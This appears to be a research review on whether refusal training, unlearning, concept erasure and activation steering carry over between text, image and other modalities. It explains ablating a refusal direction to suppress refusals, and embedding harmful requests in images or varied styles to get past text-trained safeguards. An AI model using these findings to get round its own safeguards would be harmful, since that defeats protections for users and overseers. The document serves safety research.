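# Whether behavioral control methods transfer across modalities and architectures

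## What are the control methods, and what would count as transfer?

Behavioral control methods change what a trained generative model does without building a new model from scratch. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, unlearning suppresses a body of knowledge, concept erasure suppresses a visual concept, and steering changes the model's internal state while it generates an output. Researchers developed refusal training and unlearning mainly for language models, and concept erasure for text-to-image generators. They have used steering in both, but largely in separate lines of work.

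Many current systems mix text with images, speech or video, and it would be useful if the older methods carried over to them. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) points out that harmful images and videos for safety training are much harder to collect than harmful sentences. Models that accept images therefore tend to inherit their safety behavior from the language model inside them, with little safety training of their own.

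### How the models are built

A text language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of numbers. Successive layers update these vectors, mixing in information from other tokens. The vector a layer computes for a token is called an activation, or hidden state, and usually has thousands of entries. The final layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and the model picks one, appends it to the input and repeats. Researchers call this left-to-right procedure autoregressive.

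A vision-language model adds image input to the same kind of language model. Usually, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a connecting module converts those into the format of the language model's token vectors. The language model then processes these "visual tokens" together with the written prompt and answers in text. An audio language model works the same way, but with a speech encoder. The survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025) generalizes this layout to text, image, video and audio, with an encoder for each kind of input, a shared backbone that combines them, and a decoder for each kind of output.

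Text-to-image generators have two main parts, a text encoder and a denoiser. During training, random noise is added to pictures in small steps, and the denoiser learns to predict the noise so that it can subtract it (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025, *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*). To make a new picture, the denoiser starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that guide this process. In the Stable Diffusion family, the denoiser uses these vectors through cross-attention, a computation in which each region of the emerging picture draws on the prompt tokens most relevant to it.

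The text encoder in those systems was typically CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Newer generators often use a full language model instead. The systems tested in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) include Z-Image-Turbo, which encodes its prompt with the language model Qwen3, and Qwen-Image, which uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. So the text encoder may be an obvious place to apply a method designed for language models, before the denoiser runs.

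Unified multimodal models generate both text and images. How much the two share varies a good deal. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts them into three types:

- autoregressive models, such as Liquid and Janus, which turn pictures into tokens and predict text and image tokens with one network;
- deep-fusion models, such as BAGEL, in which one transformer (the standard layered network of language models) handles text and images but produces the picture by diffusion;
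- shallow-fusion models, such as OmniGen2, in which a vision-language model passes its hidden states to a separate image-producing network.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. The same classification counts Qwen-Image as a shallow unified model, whereas Poppi and colleagues treat it as a text-to-image generator with an unusually capable text encoder. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) exclude BAGEL from their tests because, they say, it has separate weights for language and for image generation. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), early unified models often relied on one dense backbone with shared visual representations, while later ones increasingly specialize the visual pathways for understanding and for generation. We therefore can't tell much from the label "unified" about whether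 a safeguard on one output will also work on the other.

Masked diffusion language models start with every position of the answer blank and fill in the blanks over several steps, rather than from left to right. At each step the network predicts all the blanks. Under a common rule, described in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), it fills in the positions where it is most confident and leaves the rest for later steps. Each prediction can draw on text on both sides. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled this design to 100 billion parameters by converting existing autoregressive models. Two language models can therefore share a modality, and even originate from the same model, but generate text in different ways.

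### Steering by difference of means

Steering edits a model's activations during generation and leaves its weights alone. The commonest recipe needs only averages. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at a chosen layer and token position, average each set and subtract:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result, a steering vector, points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each model that controls refusal.

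They tested the direction v with two interventions. Addition tests whether v is enough to produce refusal by replacing an activation h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. It made the models refuse even harmless instructions. Ablation tests whether refusal depends on v by replacing h with h − (h·v̂)v̂, where v̂ is v rescaled to length 1 and the dot product h·v̂ measures how far h extends along it. This largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions.

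As a two-dimensional example, suppose two harmful requests have activations (4, 3) and (6, 5), with mean (5, 4), and two harmless requests have activations (1, 1) and (3, −1), with mean (2, 0). The difference between the means is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection onto v̂ is 6.2 for the harmful mean and 1.2 for the harmless mean.

Suppose a new harmless request has h = (2, 1), which measures 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Adding v with α = 1 moves it to (5, 5), which measures 7.0. That is above the harmful average, so a model whose refusals depend on this direction would probably decline. Ablating (5, 5) subtracts 7.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which measures 0. Ablating the original (2, 1) leaves the same point. Addition and ablation both leave the part of the activation at right angles to v unchanged. Ablation sets the measurement to 0, below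 the harmless average of 1.2, so an ablated request still differs from a typical harmless one.

The recipe leaves some choices open, and researchers make them differently for different models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered, and reads the activation at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeng and colleagues use the last token for text and the average over all image tokens for pictures. D'Incà and colleagues change the addition step to h + α(h·v̂)v̂, which amplifies the activation's existing component toward or away from refusal. Setting α = −1 gives ablation. Values of α from different experiments are comparable only when the vectors have similar lengths.

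Adding a fixed shift to a model's activations is the simplest of a larger family of steering methods. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas et al., 2024) shows that most earlier methods do this and differ mainly in how they compute the shift. The paper's own method also rescales each activation, because the spread of activations can differ between, say, toxic and non-toxic text, and a shift alone can push a value outside the range the model normally works in.

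Researchers agree more on how to compute a refusal direction than on what it represents. Arditi and colleagues leave open whether theirs encodes refusal or something closer to harm. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues later found cones of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, yet steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. One direction is therefore often enough to control refusal, but it doesn't fully explain how refusal works inside the model. This gap matters when interpreting whether the same direction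 appears in another modality.

### Refusal training, unlearning and concept erasure

Refusal training is fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on selected examples. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. The harmless examples keep the model from learning to refuse everything. The training changes the weights but doesn't necessarily remove what the model knows. In the ablation experiments, removing one direction was enough to bring back answers that the models had been trained to withhold.

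Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge or behavior itself. Developers fine-tune the model to perform poorly on material they want removed, such as dangerous technical knowledge, while preserving its performance on everything else. If this succeeds, the model answers questions on the chosen subject no better than chance and is otherwise unchanged. Some researchers reserve the word for a stricter goal. Xie and colleagues use "machine unlearning" to mean removing the influence of particular training examples, as a privacy law might require, so that the model behaves as if it had never encountered them.

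Concept erasure stops an image generator from producing a chosen concept, such as nudity, a painter's style or a celebrity's face, while leaving it able to draw everything else. Xie and colleagues group the methods by whether they act on the text encoder, the cross-attention that links prompt to picture, or the denoising network. A method that rewrites cross-attention needs a generator that has it, which is one reason a method that works well on one architecture can fail on another. Xie and colleagues distinguish concept erasure, which targets a concept, from unlearning, which targets a set of training examples. The distinction is loose in practice, and their survey classifies a technique called Few-shot Unlearning as concept erasure.

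### Three claims behind the word "transfer"

Researchers use "transfer" for at least three different findings, for which this report uses its own labels: method transfer, vector transfer and coverage transfer.

Method transfer means that the same procedure works on a new model or modality after being fitted again there. The fitted values themselves don't have to carry over. For example, Rodríguez and colleagues fitted their steering method on language models, where it reduced toxic text, and fitted it again on text-to-image diffusion models, where it controlled style and removed unwanted concepts.

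Vector transfer means that a vector computed in one modality or model also controls behavior in another, either unchanged or after some adjustment. Zeng and colleagues test an unchanged vector, which they compute from sentences and add to the image tokens of the same model. Poppi and colleagues have to adjust theirs because their source is a language model and their target is a separate image generator, whose activations follow different coordinates and may have a different number of entries. They fit a map between the two on 27,000 harmless texts and pass the safety vector through it.

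Coverage transfer means that a safeguard trained through one modality also works in another without further help. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the unified model Janus-Pro, with pictures of feet standing in for unsafe content. The model was first taught an obscure expression for feet, then trained on text alone to refuse requests for such pictures. The resulting safeguard depended mostly on the wording of the request. The model refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word but 24% of those that used the obscure expression, and it could still draw feet.

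Success on one of these claims is little evidence for the others. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the usual method finds a direction that controls refusal in masked diffusion models, but that adding this direction to an autoregressive model has no effect. A vector can also transfer where the method works poorly. In two of the three unified models that Zeng and colleagues studied, vectors computed from images steered image generation rather weakly, and vectors taken from text often did better.

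Likewise, a vector that works in a second modality does not imply that safety training covers that modality. D'Incà and colleagues made a vision-language model refuse more harmful images by adding a refusal direction derived from text. Without that addition, the model answered those requests, so its text safety training had not fully covered them. Coverage without vector transfer is also conceivable. If training spread refusal over many directions, the safeguard might hold in a second modality even though no single copied vector had much effect there.

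### Measures and comparisons

For models that answer in text, the usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of responses that decline the request. Many studies count refusals by matching stock phrases such as "I am sorry". This method is easy to run and repeatable, but it checks only wording, so it counts a response that apologizes and then complies as a refusal, and gibberish as an answer. Arditi and colleagues therefore also report a safety score, from a classifier that judges whether the response contains harmful content.

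Attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that yield harmful output, so lower is safer. Despite the name, the prompts need not involve any clever attack. For image generators, Poppi and colleagues use 4,703 prompts from a public collection of inappropriate requests and count an image as unsafe if either of two automatic detectors flags it. Attack success rate and refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing harmful.

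In text models, the matching side effect is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Image generators usually can't refuse in words, so researchers look for damage to their pictures. CLIP similarity measures how well a picture fits its caption. The CLIP model turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, so higher is better. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of generated pictures with a reference set. An image-recognition network extracts features from each set, and FID measures how far apart the two distributions of features are in mean and spread, so lower is better. FID depends on the reference set and the number of pictures, so figures from different papers are seldom comparable.

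A transfer claim needs comparisons as well as scores, including a comparison with a native direction, which is fitted directly on the target model or modality. The native direction shows how well steering works there without transfer. If it also has little effect, a weak result from a transferred vector is less evidence against transfer. A transferred vector can outperform the native one, so the native effect is not a ceiling, though researchers sometimes treat it as one. Zeng and colleagues divide the effect of a transferred vector by that of the native one and call the ratio recovery. For text vectors steering images, recovery averaged 1.10 in the model Emu3.5 and 1.20 in Liquid, which they attribute mostly to weak native vectors rather than to unusually strong transfer.

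Another is a random direction of the same size, added in the same place. Any large enough push disturbs a model, and a disturbed image generator may produce fewer recognizable pictures of any kind, including unsafe ones. Four rows from Poppi and colleagues' results show why the comparison matters. The transferred direction in these rows comes from the language model Llama 3.1, through a map fitted by ridge regression, a standard linear method.

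| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell: attack success | CLIP similarity | FID | Qwen-Image: attack success | CLIP similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 0.319 | 29.2 | 0.384 | 0.332 | 31.5 |
| Native | 0.085 | 0.306 | 35.3 | 0.163 | 0.318 | 34.6 |
| Random | 0.281 | 0.313 | 31.8 | 0.222 | 0.279 | 42.1 |
| Transferred | 0.110 | 0.306 | 35.5 | 0.171 | 0.319 | 33.9 |

On Flux1-Schnell, the random direction hardly changes the attack success rate, so the fall to 0.110 must come from the transferred vector's direction. On Qwen-Image, however, a random push alone lowers the rate by 0.162, about three quarters of the 0.213 that the transferred direction achieves. The quality columns show that the random direction clearly damages the images, while the transferred direction degrades them about as little as the native one does. With attack success alone, much of the apparent safety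 gain on Qwen-Image would be hard to distinguish from image damage.

Random directions also give a baseline for cosine similarity, which researchers often use to compare two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Zeng and colleagues put their random baseline at ±0.03, so a cosine similarity of 0.3 between a text vector and an image vector is far higher than chance would give.

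Harmless inputs need to be tested separately in the target modality. When D'Incà and colleagues steered the vision-language model Gemma 3 with a refusal direction computed from text, the effect depended heavily on the layer. At layer 10, the model refused 96.4% of safe images, so a test on harmful images alone would have wrongly counted that layer as a success.

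## Does text-only safety training protect a model that sees images?

Vision-language models tend to inherit their refusals from the language model inside them, because developers add vision by training on pictures with captions and questions, and very few of the pictures are harmful. If the connecting module converts images into the language model's own format, refusals learned from text should also apply to images, which would be coverage transfer.

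The published results seem to contradict each other. Some researchers found that models refused the same harmful content far less often when it was presented as an image than as text. Others used unlearning to retrain the language model on text alone, which almost eliminated harmful answers to image prompts.

### Refusal inherited from the language model

In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) built 20,531 matched pairs of harmful images and texts. They took images of alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives, insulting gestures, blood and pornography from two public collections and had another model caption each one. They then gave the model under test either the image or the caption and told it to describe the toxic content. A defense counted as successful if Llama 2 judged that the response was not toxic.

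Qwen-VL-Chat defended against 86.9% of the gun captions but only 5.7% of the gun images. Its underlying language model, tested alone, defended against 86.4% of the captions, so adding vision hardly changed how it handled text. LLaVA-1.6 fell from 51.9% on gun captions to 2.0% on gun images, and InstructBLIP fell from 39.3% to 0.8%. All three models defended against less than 6% of the images in every category.

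To find where refusal starts, Xu and colleagues looked for the layer at which apologetic words become likely. They took the component that turns the final layer's activation into next-word probabilities and applied it to every earlier layer too. If P_j(x) is the probability of word x at layer j, the change from the layer before is

D_j(x) = log [P_j(x) / P_{j−1}(x)]

The researchers told the model to apologize if the input was toxic, so that they could look for a word such as "sorry". They place the start of refusal at the first layer where such a word shows the largest increase of any word in the vocabulary. To check this, they blocked the model's attention to the toxic words in a caption, five layers at a time. Successful defenses fell most when they blocked it at the layers they had located.

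At the same refusal layers, a picture's average activation had a low cosine similarity to its caption's. Xu and colleagues concluded that the model represents the picture in a form that doesn't trigger refusal at these layers. They tested this by adding the caption's average activation to every image token's activation. This improved defenses against harmful images, especially when they did it at the refusal layers.

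The test shows that the refusal mechanism can act while the model is processing an image. It is weaker evidence that poor alignment between pictures and text causes the failure, because the added vector carries information from the caption and may help for much the same reason that pasting the caption into the prompt would.

Their remedy, text-guided alignment, changes how the model learns to see. Each training picture comes with a generated caption and a related text retrieved from a large collection. Let I, C and R be the average activations of the picture, the caption and the retrieved text at one layer. The method adds this term to the usual training loss, summed over all layers:

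−cos(I, C) + log(1 + exp(cos(R, C) − cos(I, C)))

The first part of the loss pulls the picture toward its caption. The second part is large when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the picture is, so training pushes the picture to be closer than the retrieved text. If cos(R, C) is 0.6, a picture with cos(I, C) = 0.3 gives a loss of about 0.55, and one with cos(I, C) = 0.7 gives about −0.06.

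Xu and colleagues trained a model this way on LLaVA's ordinary data, with Mistral as the language model and no safety training on images. It defended against 30.8% of gun images, 29.4% of knife images and 17.9% of alcohol images, compared with 2.0%, 1.2% and 0.3% for LLaVA-1.6, which also uses Mistral. Mistral itself defended against 52.5% of the gun captions, so for guns the method recovered a little over half of the language model's defense rate on text. Scores on general vision tests stayed about the same. The training did use some harmful text, as the retrieval collection included 5,000 toxic texts.

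### Which requests should a model refuse?

The standard behind these figures is questionable, because an accurate description of a wine bottle or a kitchen knife harms nobody, and a blind user or a content moderator may need one. Qwen-VL-Chat's 83.3% defense rate on alcohol captions could reasonably count as over-refusal. The experiment shows a large difference between text and images, but it doesn't measure how often the models did something dangerous when they failed to refuse.

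Part of *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the opposite standard. It pairs harmful pictures with unrelated, harmless questions and counts a refusal as an error. Error rates ranged from 3.5% to 41.6% across ten open models. A model trained to do well on the first test could easily do worse on this one.

A better comparison keeps a clearly harmful request the same and changes only how it is presented to the model. *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 972 paired prompts from eight categories of misuse to do this. In the image version, part of the request is in the picture instead of the prompt, often as a written phrase.

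| Model | Refused as text (%) | Refused as image and text (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6 | 0.6 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4 | 4.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2 | 49.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0 | 57.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0 | 46.9 | 22.1 |

The average fall in the four open models is 31.6 points. Zhang and colleagues made two checks on whether the models had misread the pictures and answered a milder question. Two separate judge models agreed that 97% to 98% of the harmful pairs expressed the same intent in both versions. A judge then read the answers that the open models had given instead of refusing, and found that on average 92% engaged with the harmful request, about 61% fully and 31% partly. Only 25% of LLaVA-NeXT's answers addressed the request fully, so a model that doesn't refuse does not always give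 a complete harmful answer.

The exact size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Elsewhere in the same work, undefended LLaVA refuses 25.4% of the image prompts in a 772-prompt test set. Zhang and colleagues appear to have drawn those prompts from the same set of 972, but in the table LLaVA refuses only 0.6% of the full set. A subset can't contain more refusals than the whole, so the two measurements must have differed in some other way.

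Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the refusal mechanism was missing or just inactive. They computed a safety direction from text and measured how far a harmless input had to move along it before the model began to refuse. They estimated this threshold separately for text and images. Pushing harmless image inputs that far made the four open models refuse 68% to 92% of them. Pushes of equal size in the opposite direction or at right angles produced refusals in at most 18% of cases. Without a push, 91.6% of harmful text inputs in Qwen2.5-VL were past the threshold, compared with 42.6% of their image versions. In LLaVA, the figures were 31.9% and zero.

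This supports Xu and colleagues' view that the language model keeps its ability to refuse but harmful images often fail to trigger it. Zhang and colleagues base their repair on the same idea, fine-tuning the model to move harmful image inputs just past the threshold and leave harmless ones where they were. After training on 200 pairs, the four models refused 99.8% of held-out harmful prompts on average and no more than 3.3% of harmless ones. On a separate benchmark of everyday situations, average refusal rose from 23.8% to 75.0%. The repair needs little data, but that data includes images, so these results don't show that text-only training is enough.

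Some newer models have a much smaller gap. Li and colleagues combined 472 harmful intents with eight image conditions and three kinds of written query. When the written query was harmful, adding a picture seldom changed the refusal rate much. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% of these queries with no picture and 98.1% with a harmful picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was an exception, and its refusal rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9%.

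Li and colleagues also used a neutral query that asked for the steps of whatever activity the image showed, so that all the harmful content was in the image. The ten models refused between 10.4% and 93.4% of harmful pictures and between 61.7% and 100% of images that contained harmful writing, and every model refused the writing more often. The researchers' explanation is that the model reads the words, which then trigger its text safeguard. The newest models may also have had some safety training on images, so their high refusal rates don't show that text training alone would have been enough.

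Li and colleagues found similar evidence when they searched for individual safety neurons. Using harmful text, they found 48 to 130 neurons per model that drive refusal. Resetting those neurons to their average values on harmless inputs cut refusals by 9 to 33 points. When they repeated the search with harmful images, they found between zero and nine neurons, and resetting those changed refusals by at most 6.3 points.

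Other recent models still have a large gap between text and image attacks, even when the prompt contains an explicit safety instruction. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) compares harmful requests given as text with the same kind of request written inside an image, using 100 samples and three multimodal models trained to reason before answering. Attack success rose from 0% with text to 51.5% with images in LLaVA-CoT, from 2% to 21% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL, and from 25.3% to 39.2% in R1-OneVision.

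### Unlearning from text alone

The opposing claim, that text is enough, comes from Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*. They reasoned that a vision-language model produces every answer through its language model, whatever the input. Training the language model to stop producing harmful text should therefore work for image prompts too. They took finished vision-language models, froze the vision encoder and the connecting module, and fine-tuned only the language model, with this loss:

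L = −0.5 × CE(harmful answer) + 1 × CE(refusal) + 1 × KL(original ‖ current)

CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. The first term has a minus sign, so minimizing L raises the cross-entropy of harmful answers, which makes them less likely. Researchers call this gradient ascent. The second term makes a stock refusal more likely in response to the same harmful prompts. The third term uses only harmless prompts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original model's, and keeping it low is meant to preserve ordinary abilities.

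Suppose the answer is one word, and training lowers the probability of the harmful word from 0.5 to 0.1. Its cross-entropy rises from 0.69 to 2.30, and the first term falls from −0.35 to −1.15. If the probability of the refusal rises from 0.1 to 0.5 at the same time, the second term falls from 2.30 to 0.69. The first term has no lower limit, because the harmful answer's cross-entropy keeps growing as its probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss long after that probability has become negligible, which can damage the model if the other two terms don't counteract it.

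Chakraborty and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 on harmful questions and answers in text, then tested them on two sets of attacks that combine images and text. As measured by LlamaGuard, a classifier that labels responses safe or unsafe, the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5 fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set and from 37.5% to 1.8% on the other. For LLaVA-1.6, it fell from 54.9% to 2.1% and from 40.7% to 1.6%. Accuracy on questions about ordinary pictures barely changed.

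Chakraborty and colleagues also tried unlearning with image-and-text data. Training took more than six times as long as with text alone and left attack success in LLaVA-1.5 at 28.5% and 21.0%. They concluded that adding images to the training did not help. But the comparison was uneven, because the image data came from one small collection of written requests rendered as pictures, while the text data covered a wide range of harms. When they used a broader image collection, with ordinary refusal training instead of unlearning, attack success fell to 7.9% and 6.8%. They acknowledge that the range of harms in the data probably mattered more than its modality.

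This uneven comparison also affects a result from Xu and colleagues, who report that text-guided alignment beats textual unlearning by 30.8% to 21.4% on gun images. They label the unlearning baseline "Unlearn-FigS", Chakraborty and colleagues' name for the version trained on images. If the label is accurate, Xu and colleagues didn't compare their method with text-only unlearning.

There is also evidence against the claim that the model stays useful. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated textual unlearning on LLaVA-1.5 and again got very high safety scores. But the model scored zero on two tests of general visual ability, MME and MM-Vet, because it had begun to repeat itself. Ordinary refusal training on text gave similar safety scores, and the MM-Vet score went from 29.8 to 30.6. The damage seems to come from this unlearning recipe, or from how Hu and colleagues ran it, rather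 than from text-only training in general.

### Unlearning across three architectures

Chakraborty and colleagues tested one direction, from text to images, in one family of models. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, used the same loss and the same weights in both directions, on three models that join vision to language differently:

- LLaVA-1.5 passes image features through a small two-layer network and places the results beside the text tokens.
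- InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 tokens with a module called a Q-Former, and the language model receives only those.
- IDEFICS inserts extra attention layers throughout the language model, through which the text tokens can repeatedly draw on the image.

The table gives attack success before and after unlearning, measured by LlamaGuard's classification and by the share of responses without a stock refusal phrase (the "phrase measure").

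| Model | Text unlearning, image test: LlamaGuard (%) | Phrase measure (%) | Image unlearning, text test: LlamaGuard (%) | Phrase measure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.8 → 0.4 | 85.6 → 0.9 | 36.1 → 13.9 | 73.6 → 40.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 12.4 → 0.0 | 96.6 → 4.4 | 15.3 → 2.8 | 95.2 → 3.1 |
| IDEFICS | 0.3 → 0.0 | 92.6 → 0.0 | 31.9 → 9.7 | 100.0 → 31.9 |

Text unlearning carried over to images in all three models, at least by the phrase measure. LlamaGuard rated IDEFICS almost completely safe from the start, so its ratings can't show much improvement for that model. Unlearning from images carried over to text less well, and 13.9% of text attacks on LLaVA still succeeded afterward.

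The asymmetry is hard to interpret because the tests in the two directions were quite different. The image test had 500 written requests in a single visual style. The text test had only 72 prompts, so 13.9% is ten prompts, and they ranged from blunt requests to academic questions and fictional scenarios. The harder wording of the text prompts may explain some of the asymmetry.

The usefulness checks were also limited. After text unlearning, Balaji and colleagues measured accuracy on a text-only question set where the original models scored between 3% and 10.5%, which left little room to detect damage. Without images, the test also couldn't show whether the unlearned models had started to refuse harmless pictures.

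Another experiment varied which part of the model the image unlearning could change. Training only the language model made the models safer on text, while training only the vision encoder or only the connecting part never did. This fits Chakraborty and colleagues' argument that the language model is the place to intervene, though it doesn't show how far the effect will reach.

Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how tightly each design ties images to text. InstructBLIP passes all visual information through 32 tokens, whereas LLaVA leaves image and text tokens side by side, where the language model can learn to treat them differently. Three models are limited evidence for this conclusion, and the results vary from run to run. When the experiment on parts of the model repeated the plain image unlearning with the same settings, 1.4% of text attacks on IDEFICS succeeded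 instead of 9.7%, which was lower than InstructBLIP's 2.8%.

Text unlearning also proved fragile. Balaji and colleagues tested the text-unlearned models on 90 new images of written requests in 11 styles, including other languages and fictional framings. Between 58% and 69% of the responses lacked a refusal phrase, which they describe as recovery of the suppressed behavior. The earlier 0.4% also came from images of writing, so a difference between photographs and writing doesn't explain the change. The new images differed mainly in the variety of their wording and presentation.

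How much harmful behavior came back depends on the measure. LlamaGuard judged 16.3% of LLaVA's responses to these images unsafe, 19.2% of InstructBLIP's and 39.4% of IDEFICS's. The phrase measure overcounts in some cases, because it treats a repeated "I don't know" or an echo of the prompt as a successful attack. LlamaGuard undercounts. In a sample of responses labeled by three people, it missed 74% of the unsafe ones from unlearned models. The true rate of harmful answers probably lies between the two measures.

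### Choosing which blocks to train

Balaji and colleagues propose a fix, CrossInf, that restricts unlearning to the parts of the language model that matter most to both modalities. They train with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and attaches small trainable matrices to them. A "block" is one of these attachments, such as the one on an attention component of layer 15.

CrossInf needs a few example prompts in the modality that the unlearning data lacks. For image unlearning, these are text prompts. For each block, it computes gradients on the unlearning data and on these examples. A gradient describes how the loss would respond to small changes in the block's weights, and CrossInf keeps only its size for each of the two LoRA matrices. It then combines the two sets of gradients in an influence matrix:

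IF = −G_cross C⁻¹ G_forgetᵀ

Each row of G_cross corresponds to one example from the other modality, and each row of G_forget to one unlearning example. The matrix C adjusts for the typical size of the unlearning gradients in that block. Each entry of IF estimates how much training on one unlearning example would change the model's loss on one example from the other modality. The block's score is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries, so it measures the total size of these effects regardless of whether they would raise or lower the loss.

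CrossInf then unlearns with the same loss as before, but only in the highest-scoring blocks (the top 50% for LLaVA and the top 30% for the other two models). The model never trains on examples from the other modality. The scoring adds 4% to 9% to training time.

After image unlearning with CrossInf, the attack success rate on text, as judged by LlamaGuard, fell from 13.9% to 1.4% in LLaVA, from 9.7% to zero in IDEFICS and from 2.8% to zero in InstructBLIP. These results are promising, but the counts behind them are small. In LLaVA, the number of successful prompts fell from ten to one, while the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%. The improvement in IDEFICS is about as large as the difference between the two plain runs.

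On the 90 images of writing, LlamaGuard's rate fell to zero in all three models. For LLaVA, the phrase measure fell to 47.1% when Balaji and colleagues trained 30% of the blocks. When they trained 50%, the share they had used for LLaVA elsewhere, it was 62.5%, not far below the 69.2% for plain unlearning. CrossInf probably reduces harmful answers, but many of the remaining answers may be evasive or broken, so it is less clear that the model has learned to recognize and decline the request.

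### Why the results differ

The two groups of studies tested different kinds of training. Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured the refusals left over from a language model's earlier training after other developers had added vision to it. Chakraborty and colleagues and Balaji and colleagues trained the language model again after vision was added, and penalized harmful answers directly. Making harmful answers less likely can help even if the model processes the image exactly as it did before. Balaji and colleagues found some evidence of this in LLaVA. After text unlearning, attack success on images had fallen almost to zero, but the model's activations on harmful images had a similarity of 0.95 to those before unlearning, where 1 means no change.

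The penalty on harmful answers may not be essential. Hu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 ordinary refusal training on text after vision had been attached, and its safety rate rose from 50.6% to 96.4% on one image benchmark and from 25.3% to 99.6% on another. Further text training therefore seems able to protect against many image prompts, with or without unlearning.

The content of those prompts matters just as much. Hu and colleagues found that in many image benchmarks, the written question alone reveals the harm. They had a classifier judge each image-and-text pair, and then judge the text alone. On four widely used benchmarks, it judged fewer than 1% of pairs unsafe only when the image was included. A model could therefore do well on these tests without using the images. The test on which Chakraborty and colleagues reduced attack success to 1.8% came from one of these benchmarks, JailbreakV.

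This leakage doesn't explain all of their success. In their other test set, the harmful object appears only in the image, and text unlearning still cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 75.7% to 7.5%. But the questions about the object can still sound suspicious, so the text may have helped the model even without naming the object.

Hu and colleagues built a stricter test, VLSBench, from about 2,200 image-text pairs in which the text is harmless by itself and the danger appears only when the model considers the two together. They counted both refusals and suitable warnings as safe. LLaVA-1.5 responded safely to 6.6% of the pairs before safety training, 14.0% after refusal training on text and 21.3% after refusal training on images and text. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the figures were 13.8%, 67.4% and 78.4%.

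Training with images improved safety more than text-only training in both models, but text alone gave Qwen2-VL most of the improvement. Some of that improvement may be general caution. VLSBench contains only unsafe image-text pairs, so it doesn't measure how often a model warns people about harmless ones.

VLSBench also suggests that the gap isn't only a problem of converting pictures into the right activations. If it were, replacing each picture with a written caption should restore the language model's safeguards. On a sample of 200 pairs, captions raised Qwen2-VL's rate of safe responses only from 16.0% to 22.5% and lowered InternVL2.5's from 17.0% to 11.5%. With these prompts, the models seem to have trouble recognizing that two innocent-looking pieces are dangerous together, and text-only models can fail at that too.

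The studies also measure success differently. Xu and colleagues wanted models to decline to describe an object, Zhang and colleagues counted refusals of harmful requests, and the unlearning studies mostly counted responses that a classifier called unsafe. A model that answers every harmful image with gibberish would score well on LlamaGuard, badly on the phrase measure and very badly on a test of usefulness. High safety scores after text unlearning are therefore compatible with low refusal rates in other studies, and we can't infer from either result how the same model would do on the other test.

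The direction of transfer can reverse when the aim is to remove facts instead of harmful behavior. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, made models unlearn facts about 250 people, places and other entities that the models could recognize by both name and picture. They tested each fact with questions that named the entity and questions that showed a picture of it. Unlearning from text worked poorly when the question used a picture, but unlearning from pictures and text together still worked when the question used only a name.

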